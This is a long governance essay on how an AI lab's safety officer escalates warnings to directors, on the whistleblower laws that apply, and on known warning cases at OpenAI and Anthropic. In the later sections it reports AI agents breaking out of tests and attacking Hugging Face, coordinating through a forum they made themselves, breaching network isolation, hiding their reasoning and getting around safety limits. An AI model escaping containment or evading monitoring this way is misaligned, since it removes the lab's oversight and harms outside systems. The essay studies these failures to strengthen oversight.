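A signed order would not end the officer's duties, just as a direction does not in Britain. If the officer learns on day 11 that the testers miscounted and 20 requests got through, a failure rate of 5%, the committee's order no longer fits the facts. The officer then has to write to the directors again that day.

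## When the warning is refused or ignored

The committee may read a formal warning and reject it, the committee may not reply, or a manager may stop the warning from reaching the committee. The officer should usually accept an informed refusal, follow up if there is no reply, and send the warning directly to the committee if a manager blocks it.

A safety officer can easily confuse a warning the board refused with one it ignored or never received. If the chief executive says that "the board is fine with this", the directors may have voted, one of them may have agreed informally, or nobody may have asked them. During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, engineers mistook the cancellation of someone else's request for an answer to their own. The officer should ask to see the directors' written answer and, if there isn't one, ask the company secretary whether every committee member has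 the memo.

### When to accept a refusal

The officer should accept the decision if directors with the power to make it have read the whole memo, answered its main point and ordered something lawful. In the hypothetical case, the committee's order to release the model meets that standard. Even on the officer's own figures, waiting for the fix would have cost more than the harm it was expected to prevent.

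The officer then helps to carry out the release properly, watches for anything that would end the order, and doesn't argue against it to colleagues. If directors learn that the officer will keep fighting after a refusal, they will have little reason to read the next memo with an open mind.

The officer should go back to the board once if the refusal rests on a mistake, for example if a director wrongly thought the 12 failures came from 4,000 requests. If a director stands to gain personally from the launch date, the officer should ask the other directors to decide without that director.

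A careful, lawful refusal is harder to accept when the danger is extreme. The officer may put the chance of mass deaths at one in ten, and the people who could die have not agreed to that risk, however conscientious the directors were. Going to a regulator can then be right, but the officer needs much better evidence than the original warning required, because several informed people have looked at the same facts and disagreed.

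### Going back to the directors

If the deadline passes without an answer, the officer should send a second notice the same day. It can be short: "The committee has not answered my warning of day 4. Public release remains on hold. Who will decide, and can they answer by noon tomorrow?" A second notice is reasonable because silence often has an innocent cause, such as a director being on a long flight, but a third or fourth would show the directors that missing a deadline has no consequences.

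The officer should also phone the committee's chair, who can call a meeting. If the chair is an executive or doesn't answer, the officer should try the independent directors. Approaching directors one at a time can look like lobbying, and a director who has heard only one side may promise support too early. Sending all of them the same text reduces both problems.

When a manager has held back the warning, the officer should send the memo straight to the directors rather than ask that manager to try again. The officer should add a sentence on when the directors should have received it.

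A body above the board, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, is useful if the directors are the problem. But the trustees' powers work too slowly to stop a launch, so the trustees are better placed to act on a pattern of ignored warnings than on a single warning four days beforehand.

### Refusing to sign

If a release needs the officer's signature, the officer can withhold it. This takes little effort and keeps a false approval out of the records. But a refusal can turn a duty to warn into a veto that nobody gave the officer. The officer should therefore refuse to state anything untrue, such as that the filter has passed, but should not block a lawful release that the committee has ordered.

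California's Labor Code protects employees who refuse to take part in anything that would violate a state or federal statute. It does not protect an officer who refuses to sign off on a lawful release because it seems unwise. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend protecting employees everywhere who refuse to break the law, but they do not extend this protection to refusing lawful orders.

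### What SB 53 protects

Before taking a warning outside the company, the officer needs to know whether the company could lawfully retaliate. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes a safety officer, but not many of the engineers who report problems to the officer. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

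The relevant section of the Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of two things:

- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk; or
- the developer has violated SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and truthful statements.

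The officer's 3% result is a poor fit for the danger test because a 0.5% chance of harm may not be "substantial". Kodama and Chen also list the cyber risk that SB 53 covers as autonomous attacks, so a model that only answers a human criminal's questions may fall outside it, however large the losses. The other ground is much stronger. If the 1% limit is in the lab's published framework, releasing the model breaks the law, and the officer doesn't have to predict a catastrophe.

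The employee can take the information to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The board presumably counts as having authority over the officer. Anthropic's trustees may not, because they don't run the company. Outside evaluators and journalists are not on the list. A lab that wants its officer to share the information with people like these should authorise this in writing.

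An employee who sues has to show that the protected disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, which matters because an officer can do little about a dangerous model after two years of litigation. When deciding whether to grant relief, the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence.

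### Warning as part of the job

When giving warnings is part of a safety officer's job, an employer can argue that the officer was only doing that job and was not blowing the whistle. In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a federal appeals court ruled against a personnel director who had told her company that it might be breaking overtime law. The court decided that because her job included watching for such breaches, she had not stepped outside it to make a complaint of her own. An employee from another department who gave the same warning would have had a better case.

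The argument for this rule is that an employer should be able to dismiss a bad compliance officer, even though compliance officers write critical memos every week. A court can allow this by asking why the company dismissed the officer, without excluding everyone whose job is to notice danger.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, applies to reports of legal violations "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", as Kodama and Chen quote it. SB 53's own whistleblower section lacks this wording. A court would probably still protect the officer, since SB 53 covers only people who work on risk, and excluding the reports they make as part of their job would leave very little protected. Because that is only a prediction, an officer who can point to a legal violation should do so, so that the general law applies too.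 New York's general law is better on this point because it covers warnings made as part of an employee's job, and it covers substantial and specific dangers to the public even if they break no law.

### Digital Realty and internal reports

Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, said it fired him after he told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he did not count as a whistleblower under the Dodd-Frank Act because he had not told the SEC. The act offers whistleblowers doubled back pay and a direct route to federal court.

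The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports at listed companies, including Anthropic since November 2026. But an employee normally has to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, which Somers had not done. Both laws mainly concern fraud and breaches of securities rules, so a safety warning qualifies only if it also involves such a violation, for example if the company is misleading investors about the danger.

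The ruling encourages officers to report in the wrong order. An officer who tells the board first has weaker protection while waiting for an answer than one who goes to the SEC first. The Court was following Congress's definition of a whistleblower, and Congress may have wanted to encourage reports to the SEC. If a warning involves investors, the officer should ask a lawyer about reporting to the SEC before the board's deadline expires.

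### Britain and the European Union

The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who tell their employer about a danger to anyone's health or safety, if they reasonably believe that their information shows the danger and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The danger need not be illegal, and nothing in the Act excludes warnings that workers give as part of their job.

An employer can still argue that it dismissed an officer for the way they gave a warning, not for the warning itself. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the bank dismissed its head of financial audit after she questioned the competence of a senior lawyer who disagreed with one of her findings. The Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the bank dismissed her for how she treated the lawyer and not for the finding, though she did win an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. An officer is therefore safer criticising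 the test than the chief scientist's competence.

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects internal reports and reports to authorities, but only if they concern breaches of EU law in certain fields. According to Kodama and Chen, it began to cover the AI Act in August 2026. Since that Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, a dangerous release may well be a breach. Signatories of the EU code of practice also promise not to punish people who give authorities information about systemic risks, and the code counts bad appraisals and hostile working conditions as punishment.

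| Law | Covers a warning to the board? | Covers a danger that breaks no law? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Probably | Yes, if catastrophic |
| California's general law | Yes | No |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes, if substantial and specific |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Yes, at listed companies | No |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Only if the employee has also told the SEC | No |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes | Yes, if it endangers health or safety |
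| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Yes | No |

### The federal bills in December 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of the American gap by protecting current and former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the need with an OpenAI model that broke out of a test in July 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and told the government might have had no protection, because it is unclear what law the danger would have broken.

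Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected negotiators to settle the defence bill at the same time as defence spending.

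One rival proposal, the Great American AI Act, would protect whistleblowers but override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Depending on the final wording, an officer in California could gain a federal protection and lose a state one. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes AI safeguards as a task for the Democrats who will then control both chambers. For now, the officer has to rely on the laws in the table.

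### Confidentiality agreements and equity

A confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully stop a covered employee in California from making a disclosure that SB 53 protects. British and EU law also override such agreements for protected reports, and an SEC rule bars companies from using one to stop people from contacting the SEC. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an employee give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected legal violation. An officer could therefore show the attorney general the 12 requests that got past the filter, but could not post them online.

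Despite these rules, a company can still write a frightening contract, and an officer who hasn't consulted a lawyer may obey it. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, argues that severance and nondisclosure agreements have already discouraged AI employees from approaching the government.

Losing equity may frighten people more. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57%, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, is equity. Much of an employee's equity is usually unvested, meaning the employee receives it only by staying until a set date. An officer on similar terms who lost two years of vesting would lose about $490,000 to $635,000, before any change in the share price. Ganz and Koch say courts would probably let a successful plaintiff recover lost equity, but whistleblower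 statutes rarely mention it.

Even vested equity may not be safe. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of it by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An officer should find out what the contract says about equity before taking the job.

### Taking it outside

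An outside evaluator can judge the technical evidence and may persuade directors who distrust the officer. But most evaluators depend on the lab's goodwill for access and cannot make it delay a release. Company auditors have stronger reporting duties, though mainly about illegal acts that affect the accounts. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would strengthen the evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that registered evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. That deadline would still be too slow to stop a release the same evening.

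A regulator has legal authority, and California law protects reports to regulators, among other recipients. The officer should go to a regulator when the company is breaking the law and the directors won't stop it, or when there is no time to reach them. The main drawback is a loss of trust, since researchers may stop sharing doubtful results with someone who has reported the company. The regulator may also lack the staff to understand the report quickly. EU authorities have seven days to acknowledge a report and generally three months to give substantive feedback, so reporting is more likely to help with the next release than the current one.

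Resigning ends the officer's part in a decision they cannot defend, but it also ends their access to the evidence, and the company can replace them with someone quieter. Resigning without giving reasons is worst, because the directors may assume that the officer wanted more money. An officer who has to leave should write to every director with the reasons and the warnings still unanswered. Giving the reasons publicly can have a wider effect. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon largely motivated a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. An officer cannot count on that, and one who might still change the next decision should usually stay.

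Publishing a warning informs the people who bear the risk, and sometimes nobody else will act. But it is also the least protected step. Ganz and Koch advise American legislators against trying to protect public disclosures because there is no precedent for it, but AIWI, which Koch runs, has separately proposed protecting them when other channels fail or the danger is imminent. British and EU law protect publication in limited circumstances, such as when the employee has told the authorities and they have done nothing, or when the danger is imminent.

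The unilateralist's curse, named by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, is another reason to hesitate. Suppose five employees know about the 12 answers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the public must hear about them. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. An officer who knows that four sensible colleagues have seen the same evidence and stayed quiet should ask them why before calling a newspaper. They may be afraid, in which case their silence is weak evidence about the danger.

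### Day 10

In the invented example, the committee misses its noon deadline on Wednesday, day 9, because one director is travelling and the others want to wait for him. The officer sends a second notice, and the company secretary sends the papers to the outside reader. On Thursday at 10 a.m. the chief executive orders public release for 6 p.m. that day, four days early, because a competitor is about to launch. He doesn't tell the committee. The head of the release tells the officer at 10:30.

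The officer must tell the directors at once. Telling the chief executive isn't enough, because he gave the order. The lab's rules forbid public release before the committee answers. An officer of a Delaware company who knowingly stays silent about a breach of the law may also be acting in bad faith. The officer must also refuse to sign any statement that the filter has passed.

1. At 10:35 the officer rings the chief executive to ask whether the committee has given an answer that the officer hasn't seen. It hasn't.
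2. At 10:45 the officer writes to every director: "The chief executive has ordered public release at 6 p.m. today. The committee has not answered my warning, and the filter still fails our published 1% limit. Please order a hold by 2 p.m." The officer then phones them, starting with the chair.
3. At 11:15 the officer sends the release team the rule that puts the launch on hold, with a copy to the chief executive. The team can refuse to launch, and California law should protect them, because the launch would break SB 53.
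4. At 2 p.m., if no director has acted, the officer asks the outside reader to try them and rings a lawyer about going to the attorney general.

The officer may go to the attorney general before 6 p.m., but SB 53 may not protect the officer for doing so. It protects an employee who reports that the developer "has violated" the rules, and the model isn't public yet. A court might read that wording broadly enough to protect the officer. To be safer, the officer should wait for the lawyer's advice if time allows, and report what has already happened, including the order itself and any false statement made to support it. SB 53 does not require the officer to make this report.

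The officer may not lock the team out of the release system, because the officer has a duty to warn but no authority to stop a release. The officer also should not give the 12 requests to a journalist. That would show criminals how to get past the filter, while several directors can still stop the launch with a phone call.

The chair lands at 1 p.m., reads the message and calls the other members. At 1:40 they order a hold in writing and choose option B. Twenty vetted customers get the model on day 14. Three weeks later the filter passes a new test, and the lab releases the model to everyone.

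If the chair's flight had been late, the lab would have released the model to the public at 6 p.m. The officer would then have reported a completed violation to the attorney general and asked the directors to shut off access that night. The maximum fine would have been only a twentieth of what the chief executive expected to lose by waiting.

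## What happened to warnings inside AI labs

No real AI lab seems to have publicly described a case like the invented example, in which the directors read the officer's message in time and stopped the launch. Most of the known warnings were given at OpenAI, and most of the people who gave them were researchers with no stated duty to warn the board.

### OpenAI's directors before November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025).

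OpenAI executives told the board and staff in April that a hacker had broken into the company early that year, according to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024). But Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Some directors also felt they knew too little about Altman's outside investments to tell how he might profit from OpenAI's deals, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*.

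Ilya Sutskever was both OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, so he could reach the board without anyone's permission. In October 2025 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it in a self-deleting email. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

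The memo reached directors with the power to act, and they dismissed Altman but told employees very little about their reasons. Three days later, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed their letter too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, as CNN reported in *505 OpenAI employees threaten to quit after Altman fired* (2023). Altman was back by 22 November. Secrecy may have been the only way to get the memo to the directors, but it also left staff with little reason to support the dismissal.

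OpenAI denies that Altman's dismissal was about safety. In March 2024 it announced that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety, and that his conduct had not required his removal.

The board may also have received a safety warning shortly before it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Two unnamed people told Reuters that several researchers had written to the directors about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity, according to Postimees' *Teadlased*. But another unnamed person told The Verge that the board never received such a letter.

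### Aschenbrenner's memo and other security complaints

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After a hacker took details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, Aschenbrenner shared the memo with some of the directors. Executives had concluded that the hacker had no links to a foreign government and did not tell the FBI. This account comes from a Reuters report of November 2026, which NDTV published as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

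OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. In a podcast interview that June, he said the company had accused him of leaking a planning document to outside researchers, but had also told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him. OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said that the company appreciated his concerns and that they had not led to his departure.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employer can dismiss a troublesome employee for something it would have forgiven in anyone else. The directors' response to the memo is not public. Most of the board changed in November 2023, when Altman returned. The new directors might never have learned that the memo existed, whereas a formal warning would at least have been in the company's records.

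Five unnamed people told Reuters that other employees had been raising similar concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The employees had told senior executives and the board that outsiders could get at OpenAI's technology too easily. For example, anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see technical details of many projects. Some of the employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

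OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and now regularly reviews its internal tools. One of the sources said that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. If that is right, OpenAI did much of what the employees wanted, but almost four years after the first complaints and after its own agents had attacked another company.

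In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Former employees told Reuters they weren't surprised. The case only partly supports the earlier warnings, because tighter control of code would not have kept an employee out of a conference room. But according to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, which stricter limits on document access might have prevented.

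### A conversation and an open letter

In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later risked his equity, suggested to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company should "pivot to safety" by spending more on safeguards and slowing its releases. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman agreed, but very little changed. A request this broad is easy to accept because nobody can identify when the company has failed to carry it out.

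Jan Leike, whose job was closer to a safety officer's, co-led the team working on the risks of very powerful models. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". The next month, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees published an open letter asking labs for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board. Several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to Kokotajlo in *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2024). OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". California's SB 53 has since required large developers to provide an anonymous channel of this kind.

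### Two emails before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees say the company added no security measures. The New York Times revealed the exchange on 29 September 2026 in a report DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*.

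The executives replied to the employees with a refusal, though the newspaper describes the employees as ignored. Its report does not mention the board. A designated officer who got the same answer could have taken it to the Safety and Security Committee. Two researchers who bypassed the executives would have taken a much bigger personal risk.

This is some of the best evidence in any of these cases, because reporters saw the messages themselves. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) reports that the agents communicated through a message forum they had made themselves. Someone watching the test closely might have noticed the forum, though this does not prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack.

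Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had recently expressed alarm in public. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The company believed they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

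The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's directors and three of its safety and advisory bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to do three things:

- keep its promise to bring outside safety auditors into the company;
- preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models, partly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering;
- support open discussion with outside safety organisations, with clear rules on how employees may work with them.

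OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with these recommendations. The dispute is about why it dismissed the people who made them.

| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside contacts | Part of their jobs, and discussed with directors and top executives | Broke clear policies on sensitive information |
| Wang's access to an executive's inbox | OpenAI granted it for recruiting; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive | No public comment on the details |
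| Reason for the dismissals | Safety advocacy | A "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described |

The researchers also deny giving the news outlet The Information details of new models that are harder to monitor, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. In its statement of 9 October, which Financial Express reproduces, OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company did not directly answer questions about which policies the three had broken, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

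OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to discuss individual employees, as Mowshowitz accepts. But its silence means outsiders cannot check its account, and presumably most of its staff cannot either. An employee who wants to contact an outside evaluator cannot learn from these cases what is forbidden. The researchers wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

Korbak says he contacted outside evaluators to build trust during the Hugging Face investigation, while his company was still working out its rules. Aschenbrenner's company also objected to what he had shared with outsiders. Clear written permission might have prevented much of this conflict. A safety officer should get written permission for such contacts before an incident, when the company has less reason to refuse.

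### Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026

Axios interviewed more than two dozen people and reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could release their newest models safely. Some of these models had hidden their reasoning from researchers or got around safety limits. Employees were debating whether to keep the models inside the companies or stop training new ones. Some also felt that executives were "out of touch with the severity of safety risks" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Frontier AI employees alarmed*).

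OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Axios did not name the employees who feared that executives would put profits first, or include a response from any executive, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

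People raised these worries in internal discussions, and coverage of the report mentions no formal warning to either board. The people who talked to Axios may not be typical. Wang gives better evidence that the worry is widespread. She says that she and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development, and she guesses that the signers make up 8–10% of the staff at the leading labs.

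Some leaders at the labs also called for restraint, so the dispute did not simply divide researchers from executives. Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for limiting the progress of the most powerful systems until people could reliably control them. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, after the company's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, wrote publicly that AI might destroy humanity within a decade. Hubinger's statement may have influenced Amodei, but the order of events does not prove it.

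### When the companies chose to wait

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

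The company was acting on concerns "voiced by its researchers", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). This is the closest any public case comes to a warning that stopped a release, but it isn't known whether Jain or anyone else formally warned the board, or who made the decision. OpenAI might have waited even without a warning, because of the failed tests, the heavy pressure it was under after the Hugging Face attack, or its president's White House visit scheduled for the next day.

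The decision was also temporary. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

OpenAI's other major pause followed an incident, not a warning. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had broken through its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Anthropic says it delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, but the reports do not name anyone who asked for the delay.

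### Why the known cases are a poor sample

| Warning | Form | Did it reach the board? | Best public evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security complaints, from before late 2022 | Not known | Yes | Five unnamed people |
| Sutskever on Altman, 2023 | Memo | Yes | His sworn testimony |
| Aschenbrenner on spying, 2023 | Memo | Yes, some directors | Three unnamed people and his own account |
| Kokotajlo on priorities, 2023 | Conversation | Not known | His own account |
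| Two employees on monitoring, 2026 | Emails | Not known | Messages that reporters saw |
| Three dismissed researchers, October 2026 | Open letter | Yes, it was addressed to the directors | The letter itself |
| Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal discussions | Not known | More than two dozen unnamed people |

At least four of these warnings reached the directors or were addressed to them, but only Sutskever's is known to have led the board to act. None of the people who gave these warnings is known to have had a designated duty to warn, so the cases are weak evidence of how well such a duty would work. Safety officers may rarely warn their boards, or their warnings may succeed without becoming public.

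Warnings that managers reject are much more likely to become public than those they act on. Suppose a lab's staff give 100 warnings in a year and managers act on 80 of them. People whose advice was taken have little reason to call a reporter, so perhaps 1% of the accepted warnings become public, compared with 30% of the rejected ones. The public would hear about one accepted warning and six rejected ones, and would probably conclude that the lab ignores its staff.

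Outsiders who don't know how many warnings staff gave can't tell from the number of refusals they hear about whether a lab ignores most warnings. If the managers had acted on only 20 of the 100 warnings, the public would hear of about 24 refusals. It would also hear of about 24 if staff had given 400 warnings and managers had acted on 320.

Reporters also look for warnings after something has gone wrong. If OpenAI's agents had never attacked Hugging Face, the two employees' emails would probably have stayed private. Any emails about dangers that turned out not to exist probably did stay private, which makes the people who give warnings look more accurate than they are.

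Other biases make the labs look better than they are. Some employees never raise their concerns, and others sign agreements that discourage them from talking afterwards. If a lab rejects a warning about a danger that has not yet caused harm, the warning may stay secret for years.

The large number of cases from OpenAI is weak evidence that it treats warnings worse than its competitors. OpenAI has had more publicly known incidents than other labs, and Musk's lawsuit produced sworn testimony that would otherwise not exist. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems, but much less is known about whether their employees had warned them.

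A lab could give outsiders better evidence by publishing how many formal warnings it received each year and how many it accepted, refused or left unanswered. The lab would need to define "warning", and an outside auditor would need to check the figures. The lab could publish them without revealing who gave the warnings or any technical secrets.

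## Whether an officer can be independent of the employer

Readers would learn little from published figures on formal warnings if the officer was afraid to give any. No rule can make an officer fully independent of the employer, but a board can greatly reduce the officer's dependence in some respects.

### Eight kinds of dependence

| The officer depends on others for | How this discourages warnings | A rule that helps | What the rule misses |
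| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment | The chief executive picks someone agreeable | A board committee chooses | Executives may draw up the list of candidates |
| Keeping the job | The officer fears dismissal | Only the board can remove the officer, for stated reasons | Reorganisations that leave the title and little else |
| Pay and equity | A late launch cuts the bonus, and dismissal forfeits shares | The board sets pay, and shares keep vesting after dismissal | Shares the officer already owns |
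| Budget | The team cannot afford its own tests | The board approves staff and computing power | Help that other teams give as a favour |
| Information | Researchers stop sharing doubtful results | A right to see every test and attend release meetings | Anything nobody writes down |
| Other duties | The officer judges work that they also manage | A ban on running research or products | Loyalty to a former team |
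| Career prospects | The officer wants a promotion | A guaranteed next post | The officer's reputation at other labs |
| Belief in the mission | The officer thinks a delay would help a worse lab | Reviewers who do not share the belief | Most of it |

Rules work much better on decisions that somebody has to sign, such as a dismissal or a budget, than on everyday treatment of the officer. In the invented example, the officer got the directors to stop a launch that the chief executive had ordered. The chief executive could respond by leaving the officer out of planning meetings and offering the officer's best tester a better job. Each step would have an innocent explanation, so the officer would struggle to prove that either was a punishment.

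Of the threats to an officer's independence, belief in the mission is the hardest to deal with because it can be sincere and even correct. Many people join a lab because they think powerful AI is coming anyway and that a careful company should build it first. An officer who thinks this will see a three-week delay as a danger in itself, and may talk themselves out of a warning before anyone applies pressure.

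### Evidence from banks

Banks provide some of the best evidence on whether independence matters, because many had a chief risk officer when the financial crisis began in 2007.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management of more than 70 large American bank holding companies. A company scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its five best-paid executives or its board's risk committee met often. Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses the next year.

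Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) looked at whom the risk officer reports to in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They studied 372 American banks, but had details about the risk officer for only about 85. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board had smaller share losses in the crisis, and a better return on equity (a measure of profit), than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More general signs of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, mostly did not help.

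These correlations cannot show that changing the reporting line makes a bank safer. A cautious board may choose both a powerful risk officer and safer loans, and a reckless board that copied only the reporting line might gain nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each company with itself over time, but a board can become more cautious in the same year that it promotes its risk officer. The second result comes from only about 85 banks, so a few unusual ones could have affected it.

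Share returns are a poor measure of safety for an AI lab because a model could do terrible damage to hospitals without costing shareholders much. Still, both studies support the same conclusion, and letting the officer report to the board would not take much money or effort, so a lab has little reason to wait for better evidence.

### Bias that the officer does not notice

Auditors, like safety officers, judge the companies that pay them. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors read five ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. The first group was on average 30% more likely to decide that the company's accounts followed the rules, even though the clients were imaginary and the auditors had no real business to lose.

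Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people with a conflict of interest know that it biases them. Participants played advisers to the buyer or the seller of a company and gave public estimates of its value. They also gave private estimates, which were rewarded for accuracy. The private estimates favoured their own side much as the public ones did, so the participants seem to have believed them.

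These were short exercises, and a real officer has more time to notice a mistake. But years of working with the same people might also strengthen the bias. An officer with perfect job security could still look at the 12 requests that got past the filter and sincerely decide that they were harmless, because the release team are friends and the launch matters to everyone. It would help if an outside expert rated the 12 answers before learning the officer's opinion or the launch date.

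### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS. He said he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was dangerous. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in late 2004. By Moore's account, his replacement was a sales manager who had never worked in risk.

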